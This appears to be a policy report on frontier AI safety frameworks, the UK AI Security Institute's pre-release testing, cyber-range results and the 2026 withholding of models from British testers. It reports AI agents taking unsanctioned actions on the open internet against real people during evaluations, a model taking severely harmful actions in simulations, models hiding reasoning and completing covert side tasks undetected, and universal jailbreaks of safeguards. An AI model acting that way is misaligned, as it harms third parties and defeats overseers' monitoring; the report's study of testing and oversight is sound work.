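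Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not. The objection is serious because Anthropic's policy had been evidence that a leading company could bind itself without a law. The new risk reports may well give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but they do not commit the company to stopping.

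Meta and OpenAI also changed their rules. Meta's second version gives more detail on how it identifies risks, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought it weakened the company's position on pausing and criticised Meta for not disclosing its thresholds. OpenAI now has two frameworks. The older, the Preparedness Framework, lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to competitors. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. It covers models OpenAI uses internally only in some cases. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI said it was rewriting its main safety document, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

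### Whether a looser framework breaks the Seoul commitments

A company can raise a threshold without breaking the Seoul commitments, which provide for frameworks to evolve as long as companies are open about the changes and give reasons. Anthropic disclosed and explained its changes at length. Google DeepMind and xAI are easier to fault, because Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several of their changes. Those changes nonetheless drew much less criticism than Anthropic's.

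Companies made the promise to stop in the Seoul commitments themselves, so a company cannot cancel it by rewriting its own framework. Since commitment IV has no exception for competition, a framework that makes stopping depend on competitors appears inconsistent with what the company signed.

The company can still avoid the commitment, however, because it decides which risks are intolerable. It could count only the risk that its model adds to the danger already posed by competitors' models. Once a competitor had released something equally dangerous, the added risk would be small, and the company could release its own model without crossing its threshold. The Seoul text doesn't prohibit this, though it would defeat the commitment's purpose, since each company could justify its release by pointing to the others.

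Even on a stricter reading, a company would break its promise not to develop or deploy a model only if it went ahead after judging the model's remaining risk to be above its own threshold. No signatory has publicly admitted to doing this. Such an admission is less likely under a weaker framework, because the company has fewer ways to fail it.

### What companies have done to limit risk

Counting the signatories that have published safety frameworks is much easier than establishing whether the commitments have made any model safer. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had implemented most of the safeguards in its framework, and the Institute recorded the same for Meta. The Institute described implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. It could not verify what companies told it.

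Companies' decisions to hold back models provide better evidence. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. In June 2026 it released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Signatories promised this kind of caution, but the promise may not have been the reason for it, since a company also has commercial and legal grounds for not releasing a powerful hacking tool.

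OpenAI has twice stopped work on its models. On 18 August 2026 it disclosed a two-week pause in training, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked to a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many jobs stayed on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The company also expanded its automated monitoring. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test.

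A second pause followed. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

The pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes accept delay for safety, which framework scores cannot measure. They were also short and followed security problems. Commitment IV is meant for a harder case, in which a company cannot make a valuable model safe enough and has to give it up while its competitors continue. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the leading companies now preferred to talk about "pacing". Anthropic argued that its guardrails already prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

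Outsiders also have little independent evidence about the risk assessments on which the commitments depend. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It said that outside testers finished only after its own staff had used the models broadly for a period.

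## How the AI Security Institute tests models before release

Checking a developer's risk assessment requires access to the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) often gets this access before release through arrangements that no court would enforce, namely an understanding reached at Bletchley Park in 2023 and later agreements with individual companies.

### What the agreements oblige companies to do

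On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government published a chair's statement on safety testing. The governments and companies in that session, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed that both had a role in testing the next generation of models before and after release, particularly for risks to national security, safety and society.

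A chair's statement records what the chair thought the participants had agreed, and nobody signs it. This probably explains why later official accounts of the agreement differ. The statement did not specify which models companies would hand over, how early, for how long, or with which safeguards removed, so a company could give the Institute a nearly finished model for two days and claim to have honoured the agreement.

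Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four leading developers had not given the Institute access to their latest models before release, and that Google DeepMind had come closest. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in each country and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Clegg had a point about duplication, but governments could reduce it by sharing the work, as the British and American institutes had already agreed to do.

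Access improved in the summer of 2024. In June, Anthropic said it had given the Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that the Institute had shared its results with its American counterpart. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute covering access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements made joint testing easier, though they gave Britain no rights.

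The UK government has since signed memoranda of understanding with several developers:

- Anthropic's, of February 2025, is mostly about using AI in public services. It also provides for work with the Institute on capabilities and security risks.
- OpenAI's, of July 2025, covers investment and public services as well, and adds a programme for sharing technical information with the Institute.
- Google DeepMind's, of December 2025, is a research agreement with the Institute itself. The two plan to share models, data and ideas, and to publish together on subjects such as monitoring a model's reasoning.

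Memoranda of this kind are statements of intent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's are expressly not legally binding, and neither company promised to submit every frontier model or to wait for the Institute's results. The Google DeepMind memorandum probably helps research most, because joint projects need sustained access. But a company can share a model for a study of its reasoning and still release its next model without the Institute testing it.

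AISI tells job applicants on its homepage that it has "priority access to top models". Published tests suggest that this is usually true of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How a test runs

The Institute and the developer agree on the terms of each test in private, but the published tests are similar enough to show how the process usually works.

The two sides first agree on what to test. The Institute's main areas are chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, the ability to act autonomously, and the strength of a model's safeguards. It has added others as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a September 2026 model, has sections on the Institute's evaluations of alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended) and monitorability (how easily an overseer can spot misbehaviour).

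Testers need a model's protections switched off to measure what it can do, and switched on to find out whether the protections work. For its cyber tests, the Institute usually gets a version with them off. Developers normally run classifiers alongside their models, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests. AISI's *Incident Report* says the Institute can disable these as a "trusted testing partner". Almost no one outside the companies has this access, so a member of the public testing the released product could not reproduce the results.

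For safeguard tests, a developer may also show the testers how its defences work. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the Institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the internal reasoning of the systems that monitor for misuse. With this information, testers can find weaknesses in days that might take an attacker months, so a safeguard that fails such a test may still stop most criminals.

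The Institute usually has little time to test a model before release. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest cyber test from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The Institute may have had the model for longer and run other tests on it, but it had little time to analyse the results of this test before the launch.

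*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) gives a more detailed schedule for another external evaluator's biological testing of the same model. SecureBio got access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later, and received updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, 18 days after getting access. OpenAI was still changing the model's safeguards halfway through, so SecureBio had one week with versions close to the launch product.

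During a test, the Institute's staff give the model the same task many times, because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for such tests, the model works as an agent, planning and taking many steps without human help. The staff then read or scan the records of what it did. Long tasks are hard to fit into a short testing period. An attempt that takes two days leaves no time to re-examine it if something goes wrong, and a slow but capable model could seem weaker than it is.

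The Institute then reports to the developer. Results may also go to ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority.

Publication is the last step. A developer chooses what to include about the Institute's work in its system card. The Institute also publishes reports under its own name, sometimes after the model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, came out on 17 November, and the Institute's cyber results followed on 1 December. The Institute has good reasons to withhold some details, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard, but it has sometimes withheld much more. Its first results, published in May 2024, covered five models identified only by colours. Readers learned that all five were easy to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards), but not which companies had made them.

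### When the Institute and a developer disagree

If the Institute and a developer disagree about a release, the developer decides. In February 2024 the government told the Financial Times that it would expect companies to act on any risks the Institute found before they launched a model. Companies had been asking how long tests would take and how the feedback would work, and they did not accept that they had to delay or change a release because of the results. Neither side has publicly moved far from its position since.

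The Institute might find, five days before a launch, a method that reliably makes a model help with cyber-attacks. The developer might reply, perhaps correctly, that few attackers would discover the method and that its staff can block accounts that use it. The Institute can show the developer more evidence, ask for a delay, and warn ministers and the NCSC, and a minister can call the company's chief executive. If the developer still launches on time, it breaks no law and probably none of the Seoul commitments.

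Publishing the dispute would be the Institute's strongest response, but also its riskiest. A warning that a product is unsafe could embarrass the developer into acting, but it might also alert criminals to the weakness. The Institute will also want access to the same company's next model in a few months and, unlike an inspector with a legal right of entry, it has to consider whether the company will refuse. Its reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have still been blunt, though mostly about capabilities, which developers often advertise themselves. The Institute has not publicly said that a company should not have released a model, which would strain the relationship much more.

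### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024

The British and American institutes published the results of their first joint tests in November and December 2024. They tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. Both developers gave the institutes access before release. The institutes compared each model with earlier ones on biology, cyber-attacks, and software and AI development. They also examined Claude's safeguards.

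The cyber tasks were modest by today's standards. The American institute used 40 public challenges in which a model has to find and exploit a flaw in insecure code. Claude solved 32.5% of them, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. o1 solved 45%, including some cryptography problems that none of the other models had solved. Claude also solved 36% of the British institute's own tasks at the level of a cyber security apprentice, while the best comparison model solved 29%.

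The safeguard result was worse for Anthropic. The American testers got round Claude's built-in protections in most cases, using jailbreaks that were already public. Anthropic had released the model on 22 October 2024, about a month before the institutes published this result. The release was defensible, because Anthropic had judged that the model was not capable enough to need its stronger protections, and weak safeguards matter less when a model can do little harm. Neither institute reported that its findings had changed either release. They also cautioned that their time and resources had been limited.

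These tests therefore helped the institutes more than they improved the safety of the two models. They showed that a developer could give two governments temporary access to an unreleased model without leaks or long delays, which some companies had doubted months earlier.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

By 2026 the Institute had moved from short puzzles to simulated attacks on whole networks. One test network, The Last Ones, imitates that of a small, weakly defended company. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and the Institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

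Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The Institute reported in April that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the steps on average. The range had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute had therefore shown that Mythos Preview could attack a small, vulnerable network by itself if someone gave it access, but not that it could break into a well-run company.

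Anthropic had announced on 7 April that it would offer the model only to selected organisations, so the Institute's result came out before any general release. The report came after that decision and cannot have prompted it, though private feedback might have contributed. The published test was still useful because Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as dangerously powerful, and a government body had now found strong evidence for part of that claim.

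OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed Anthropic's model as the second to complete one of the Institute's full attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Institute took this as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models. Holding back a single model therefore gives defenders extra time only until a competitor releases a similar one.

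### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy

The Institute spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. The range represents a fictional company doing sensitive research, and its builders followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one had none that the builders knew of, so a model had to find one they had missed.

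*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with three separate parts, for corporate systems, management and research. A model started on a machine connected to the network but had no password for the network. It had to gain administrative control of the research part, and the Institute gave it no help beyond stating this objective.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
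|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin reported that the fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who leads the Institute, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence but do not mean that the model never fails. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding every time. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out runs that did not finish, and would overstate its success rate if any of them stopped because the model was making no progress. Even on the most cautious reading, both models succeeded in most of their attempts at a task that OpenAI's previous model could not do at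 all.

The comparison with real companies is much less certain, and the Institute disclosed the reasons. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The network's computers ran automated protection, but there was no security team, human or AI, to investigate alerts and remove the intruder. This is probably the most important omission, because an attack that lasts 15 hours gives a competent team many chances to notice it, and a model that had to stay hidden might need longer or fail. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well with the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

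The Institute also misconfigured the range's router, which let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine when they should first have had to break into the outward-facing systems. Zorz lists this error among several caveats, but it deserves more weight than most because it concerns the claim that made Zero Energy special, that the network was properly secured and had no easy way in. The models then still had to defeat hardened services, and the Institute saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Repeating the test with the router fixed would show how much the error helped them.

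Other conditions may have made the models look weaker than they are. The Institute noted that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the agent could improve the results. Real networks also tend to be larger and messier than Zero Energy, with old systems and careless users that give an attacker more to exploit. But most organisations now depend on cloud services, which the range did not include.

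The Institute finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before its release. It is less clear when the Institute ran GPT-6 Astra on the range. OpenAI's system card shows that the Institute had evaluated that model in other ways by September, but it may have done the cyber runs later, especially since the range took so long to build.

No public evidence indicates that the results delayed or altered either release. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its framework. The Institute said its results supported that rating for both models. Outside confirmation makes a company's judgement of its own model more credible, but OpenAI had reached the less convenient conclusion by itself. The Institute's work would matter more if a developer placed its model below a threshold and the test showed otherwise.

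The results had their clearest effect outside OpenAI, where the NCSC responded by urging organisations to reassess their risks and resilience. The advice came two weeks after the launch, but companies that may have to defend themselves against such models could act on it whether or not any developer changed its plans. The Institute expects to test other developers' models on the range too.

### The Institute's own incident

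On 28 July 2026, the Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The Institute found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents under test had taken unsanctioned action on the open internet directed at real people and organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of resulting harm.

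The Institute stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also ended related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. According to Cyber Daily, it made the incident public on 4 August, one week after discovering it. By then it had contacted GitHub, whose platform was involved, and other affected parties. It also published a technical report and said it planned an independent review by METR. It resumed its riskiest tests on 1 October, about nine weeks after halting them.

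The disclosure was quick and unusually candid, but the explanation was less reassuring. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In some runs it had also misconfigured the instructions, which made the task seem impossible by the intended route. Another factor the Institute identified, according to the legal news service Out-Law, was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

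The behaviour began on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. General security monitoring caught it, because the Institute had no system for watching these evaluations as they ran. The Institute, which measures how fast AI is improving, acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and had not revisited that decision fast enough as models improved.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament on 7 September, Narayan (2026) discussed the Institute's incident alongside others at OpenAI and Anthropic. He stressed that all of them had happened in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. But he also wrote that existing good practice and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". Some of that good practice was advice from the NCSC, so the Institute had not fully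 followed the recommendations of another part of the government.

The Institute promised tighter limits on internet access, monitoring that can block an agent while it is working, and checks that a task can be solved as intended. It also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. Restricting internet access makes a test safer, but the results may understate what the model can do, because an agent without access cannot download tools as a real attacker would.

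It is hard to believe that this incident was a stunt to show off the developers' new products, because the Institute had to admit to its own failings. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected this of the summer's incidents. A better criticism is that the Institute asks companies for their most capable models with the protections removed, so it has to be at least as careful with them as the companies are. No statute sets a security standard for the Institute as a tester. After the incident, a developer that wanted to refuse access had a respectable reason to do so.

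The pause also exposed a weakness in relying on one public body, because developers did not have to wait for the Institute to be ready. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, while the riskiest tests were on hold. The pause did not stop all of the Institute's work, as its sections in that card show that it evaluated the model's alignment and monitorability.

### Evidence that testing makes models safer

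The best evidence that testing leads to changes comes from safeguards, where testers can give the developer a specific weakness to fix. Anthropic said in September 2025 that the British and American institutes had found ways round the filters it was developing, including one so general that it restructured them. OpenAI said the same month that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that it had changed its systems in response. These are the companies' own accounts, and they had no reason to mention reports they ignored. But the examples are specific, and the companies would have looked better if the testers had found nothing.

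In an independent example from a private evaluator, SecureBio noticed that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening meant to stop people obtaining dangerous biological material. Earlier models had refused more often. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full protections had refused throughout, so the public would probably have been safe from this weakness, but the fix restored a second layer of defence in case the first failed.

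There are signs that such work strengthens safeguards. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. Experts at the Institute needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that works across many harmful requests) for biological misuse in the first model, and more than seven hours in the second. The developers' own efforts must account for much of the improvement. The Institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

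A case from April 2026 shows both the value of this testing and how short access limits it. The Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI then made several changes to its safeguards. But the version it sent back had a configuration problem, so the Institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model, and the Institute could only record that it had been unable to verify the fix. If testing had been a legal duty, a regulator could have required a working version and another week to test it.

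Testing capabilities has a weaker link to safety than testing safeguards. A developer can patch a jailbreak, but it cannot easily remove a model's ability to attack networks without making it worse at ordinary programming. If a capability test produces an alarming result, the developer's main options are to restrict access, strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. The Institute's cyber results have informed the government and the NCSC, and may have influenced companies privately. There is no public evidence that its capability findings changed release decisions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Mythos Preview or the two Astra models.

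These capabilities are also spreading to models that the Institute cannot usefully test in advance. The Institute found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Two of the open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, came from Chinese developers. The Institute can study such models as soon as they appear, without asking permission, but users can remove their safeguards and the developer cannot recall them. A finding after release can therefore help defenders prepare, but it cannot lead to a fix that reaches every copy.

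Selective publication makes the Institute's testing harder to judge. Outsiders see only the tests that the Institute or a developer chose to describe. They cannot tell how many models the Institute never received, how often companies refused its requests for more time, or how many of its warnings made no difference. The Gemini 2.5 Pro episode showed that the public may not even know whether a test took place. The Institute could fix part of this, without a statute or any risk to security, by publishing for each major release whether it had access, from what date, with which safeguards removed, and whether the developer acted on its findings. Companies might object, but a developer that gives early access and fixes the problems testers find would have little to lose.

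## When models were withheld from the Institute in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, its most capable model at the time, without first giving it to the AI Security Institute. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the Institute until the US government had tested them. By mid-October the White House had reportedly changed its mind.

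### American control over access before September

The US government had begun to influence who could use the most powerful American models in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that cut off foreign users. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department was concerned that people could get round the models' safeguards. The controls ended on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned only to a set of American organisations, with US government approval.

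Mythos 5 was restricted to American organisations, but this did not yet exclude the British government. The Institute got access to the model and was testing it in July when agents took unsanctioned actions on the open internet.

In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating who could have the newest models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI used to make themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of CNBC's report. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, because the government can ask a company to limit a release without requiring approval for releases in general. But a company that had recently been subject to export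 controls knew that the government could turn a request into an order.

### The release of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the two forms in which the company released its September model. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with safeguards that block some work in biology and cyber security. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users, and was "only available to a set of US organizations". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners.

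About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the Institute had not received Mythos 5.1, although similar American organisations had (relayed in Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). It was the first time Anthropic had excluded the Institute from pre-release testing. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the decision caused concern in Whitehall and at the Institute. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that the Institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

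Anthropic gave no reason, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the decision to the Institute's July findings about Mythos 5. American pressure is the most likely explanation, given what Anthropic wrote about working with the government. But Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) pointed out that the Institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5 under similar limits, so this explanation is incomplete. The July incident may also have influenced the decision. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the incident, and said that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed to it.

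The Institute probably lost less on cyber security than the headlines suggested. Its riskiest tests were on hold until 1 October, so it could not have repeated the July evaluation on Mythos 5.1 before launch even if Anthropic had sent it the model. That was unfortunate, because the Institute was well placed to check whether the improvement Anthropic reported was real. In the company's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

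The Institute missed out on more in the areas where its work had continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what its written reasoning shows and at completing covert side tasks undetected. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the recent incidents in cyber evaluations. A second government's view on either point would have been useful before launch.

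Mythos 5.1 still had some outside testing. METR, a private nonprofit, examined how far the model could automate AI research, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, and private nonprofits do not normally have access to secret information about weapons. The need for that access was one reason for creating a state testing body.

Anyone, including the Institute, could use Fable 5.1 from the first day. But with the safeguards on, the Institute could learn much more about the safeguards than about the model behind them.

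### The White House request

On 22 September, the day Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House request. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior administration official told Politico that testing American companies' models in the United States first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

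The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is reasonable for a model that can find unknown software flaws, because each additional holder is another place it could leak from. The Institute had also weakened its own case with the July incident. But British testers were probably not the weakest point. Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the Institute, said in October that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models.

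American testing can come first without preventing British testing if the developer leaves enough time for both. The Institute often gets only days with a model before release. If an American review takes up those days and the developer keeps to its launch date, a request to wait has the same effect as a refusal. The Institute did evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 was released. Either the Americans had finished with that model early or the request did not yet apply to it.

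Neither company would discuss the request with reporters, according to Stan, and the White House did not answer their questions. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats the 22 September releases as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. That may be right, but the companies did not confirm it, and the Institute may already have seen these three models despite the request to hold back new ones.

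### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped its request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Reuters summary in The Straits Times, said American developers could again give the Institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister, and said the change covered Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

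Much of this story rests on officials whom the newspapers did not name.

| Claim | Named source in the coverage | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations | Anthropic | – |
| The Institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director | The Financial Times' report |
| The White House asked both companies to wait | None | A senior American official and a British official, both unnamed |
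| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request | None | Politico's view that Anthropic appeared to have agreed |
| The companies withheld the models released on 22 September | None | Kelly's account, which draws on Politico |
| The White House dropped the request | None | The Telegraph's report, and the Institute's later access to an OpenAI model |

The request is well supported, because officials of both governments confirmed it to different news organisations, but its date is much less certain. Butcher wrote that the White House gave the instruction in September and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so either the instruction came earlier or Anthropic acted without it. Butcher also called it an order, whereas Politico had described a request, which a company may lawfully refuse.

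The length of the interruption is uncertain too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put it at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It was 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

The Institute regained early access to OpenAI's models in time to test GPT-6.2 Astra before its November launch. It is less clear whether Anthropic gave the Institute early access to Claude Mythos 5.2, which it introduced in November. The Institute's December report on Zero Energy does not settle this, because it covered only OpenAI's models.

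### Whether anyone broke a commitment

Anthropic almost certainly did not break the Seoul commitments. They do not promise governments access to models before release, and any special role they give a government goes to the company's home government, in this case the United States. Anthropic also used an independent evaluator, which the text did not strictly require.

The Bletchley understanding of 2023 is a closer fit, since Anthropic and OpenAI agreed there that governments had a role in testing new models before release. But the chair's statement did not give that role to any particular government, so American testing alone would satisfy its wording. Anthropic's 2025 memorandum with Britain is expressly non-binding and does not cover every model. Anthropic therefore disappointed a reasonable British expectation without breaking a written promise.

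It is hard to blame the companies much for going along with the White House, because their own government could do far more to them than Britain could, as the June export controls had shown. Their silence is easier to criticise, since either company could have said that it wanted to share its models with the Institute and was waiting for American approval. That would have told the British public why the tests had not happened.

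### What Britain could have done

Ministers had several options short of legislation, and lobbying in private was probably the best of them. They could have publicly named Anthropic for not submitting the model, as the Commons science committee had recommended in 2024 for such cases, but this would have pressured the wrong party if the US government was behind the decision. They could also have threatened the companies' public-sector work, but they might have lost more cooperation than they regained.

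A statute would have helped little with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer that version in Britain and a duty attached to sales there would not have covered it. Fable 5.1, however, has the same weights and was on general sale. Parliament could have required Anthropic to give the Institute a copy without safeguards before selling Fable 5.1 to British customers.

Such a duty would have given the companies some grounds to resist what was only a request. A company could have told the White House that British law required it either to share the model or to launch later in Britain, and that a delay would cost it money. Without the duty, neither company had a legal reason to resist.

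But the US government could have responded with another export ban. The company would have had to obey it, and British customers would have waited for the model until the two governments reached an agreement. A British regulator would also have had to decide whether to fine an American company for doing what the White House wanted, and ministers might well have preferred no fine. A statute would therefore have helped most against a mild American objection and hardly at all against a determined one.

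A narrower law could have worked whatever Washington did. Parliament could require developers to declare, when they put a frontier model on sale in Britain, whether the Institute has tested it and, if not, why. Britain would still have lacked early access, but it would not have depended on newspapers to learn that the Institute had not tested a model.

Ministers use the risk of losing access as an argument against a bill. In September Britain lost access without having passed one.

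### Washington's permission

One reading of the episode is that Britain has early access only while the American government permits it. That government interrupted and then restored the arrangement without changing a law. In July, Constantin (2026) had already described power shifting from the companies to the government in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. On this reading, the Institute's good relations with developers matter less than they used to, because a developer may want to cooperate but be unable to.

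On a more hopeful reading, the Institute proved valuable enough to protect. A minister took up its case, and an administration that had objected to foreign testers gave way within weeks. Butcher called the result "a big win for the UK". The companies also had reason to want the Institute back, because its testers had found weaknesses in their safeguards that the companies could fix before launch.

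The evidence better supports the first reading. The speed of the reversal suggests that American officials saw little benefit in keeping the Institute out, but they may have had other reasons for changing course. Trump's AI task force had announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, and Reuters took the reversal as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work generally. If that softer stance is why access returned, a harder one could end it again. The Telegraph's report also did not show that Washington had promised not to interfere again.

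The Institute tested models in 2024 together with the American government's testing body, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. A rule that puts American tests first makes the two compete for the few days before a launch. Britain would lose much less from such a rule if the Americans shared their results promptly or let British staff join their tests. Either arrangement would again depend on American consent, but it would be easier to defend in Washington than a separate British right of access to every new model.

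### Whether the Institute should rely less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that early access to models has made the Institute effective, but argue that it can no longer count on that access. They also see growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. They want the Institute to become useful in ways that do not depend on early access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose, among other things, that the Institute support Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test AI systems and check claims about them. The Institute already publishes Inspect, a free evaluation tool that several other national institutes use. It could develop Inspect into an industry standard and help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify those firms. They acknowledge that this would go beyond the Institute's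 present remit as a security research body and would need a political decision.

They also want it to lead research on neglected problems, such as verification and ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. They think Britain could act as an honest broker because the Institute belongs to neither AI superpower. The September episode complicates this, since a body that needs American permission to see American models may not look very neutral to China. Losing access to models should harm verification research less than most other research, because researchers can develop many of the methods on models that are already public.

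They warn against stretching the Institute's technical staff too thinly and oppose making it a research funder, although it already gives grants to outside researchers. The warning also applies to their own proposals, because engineers writing procurement standards would have less time to test models. The Institute's skill at testing is the main reason developers want to work with it.

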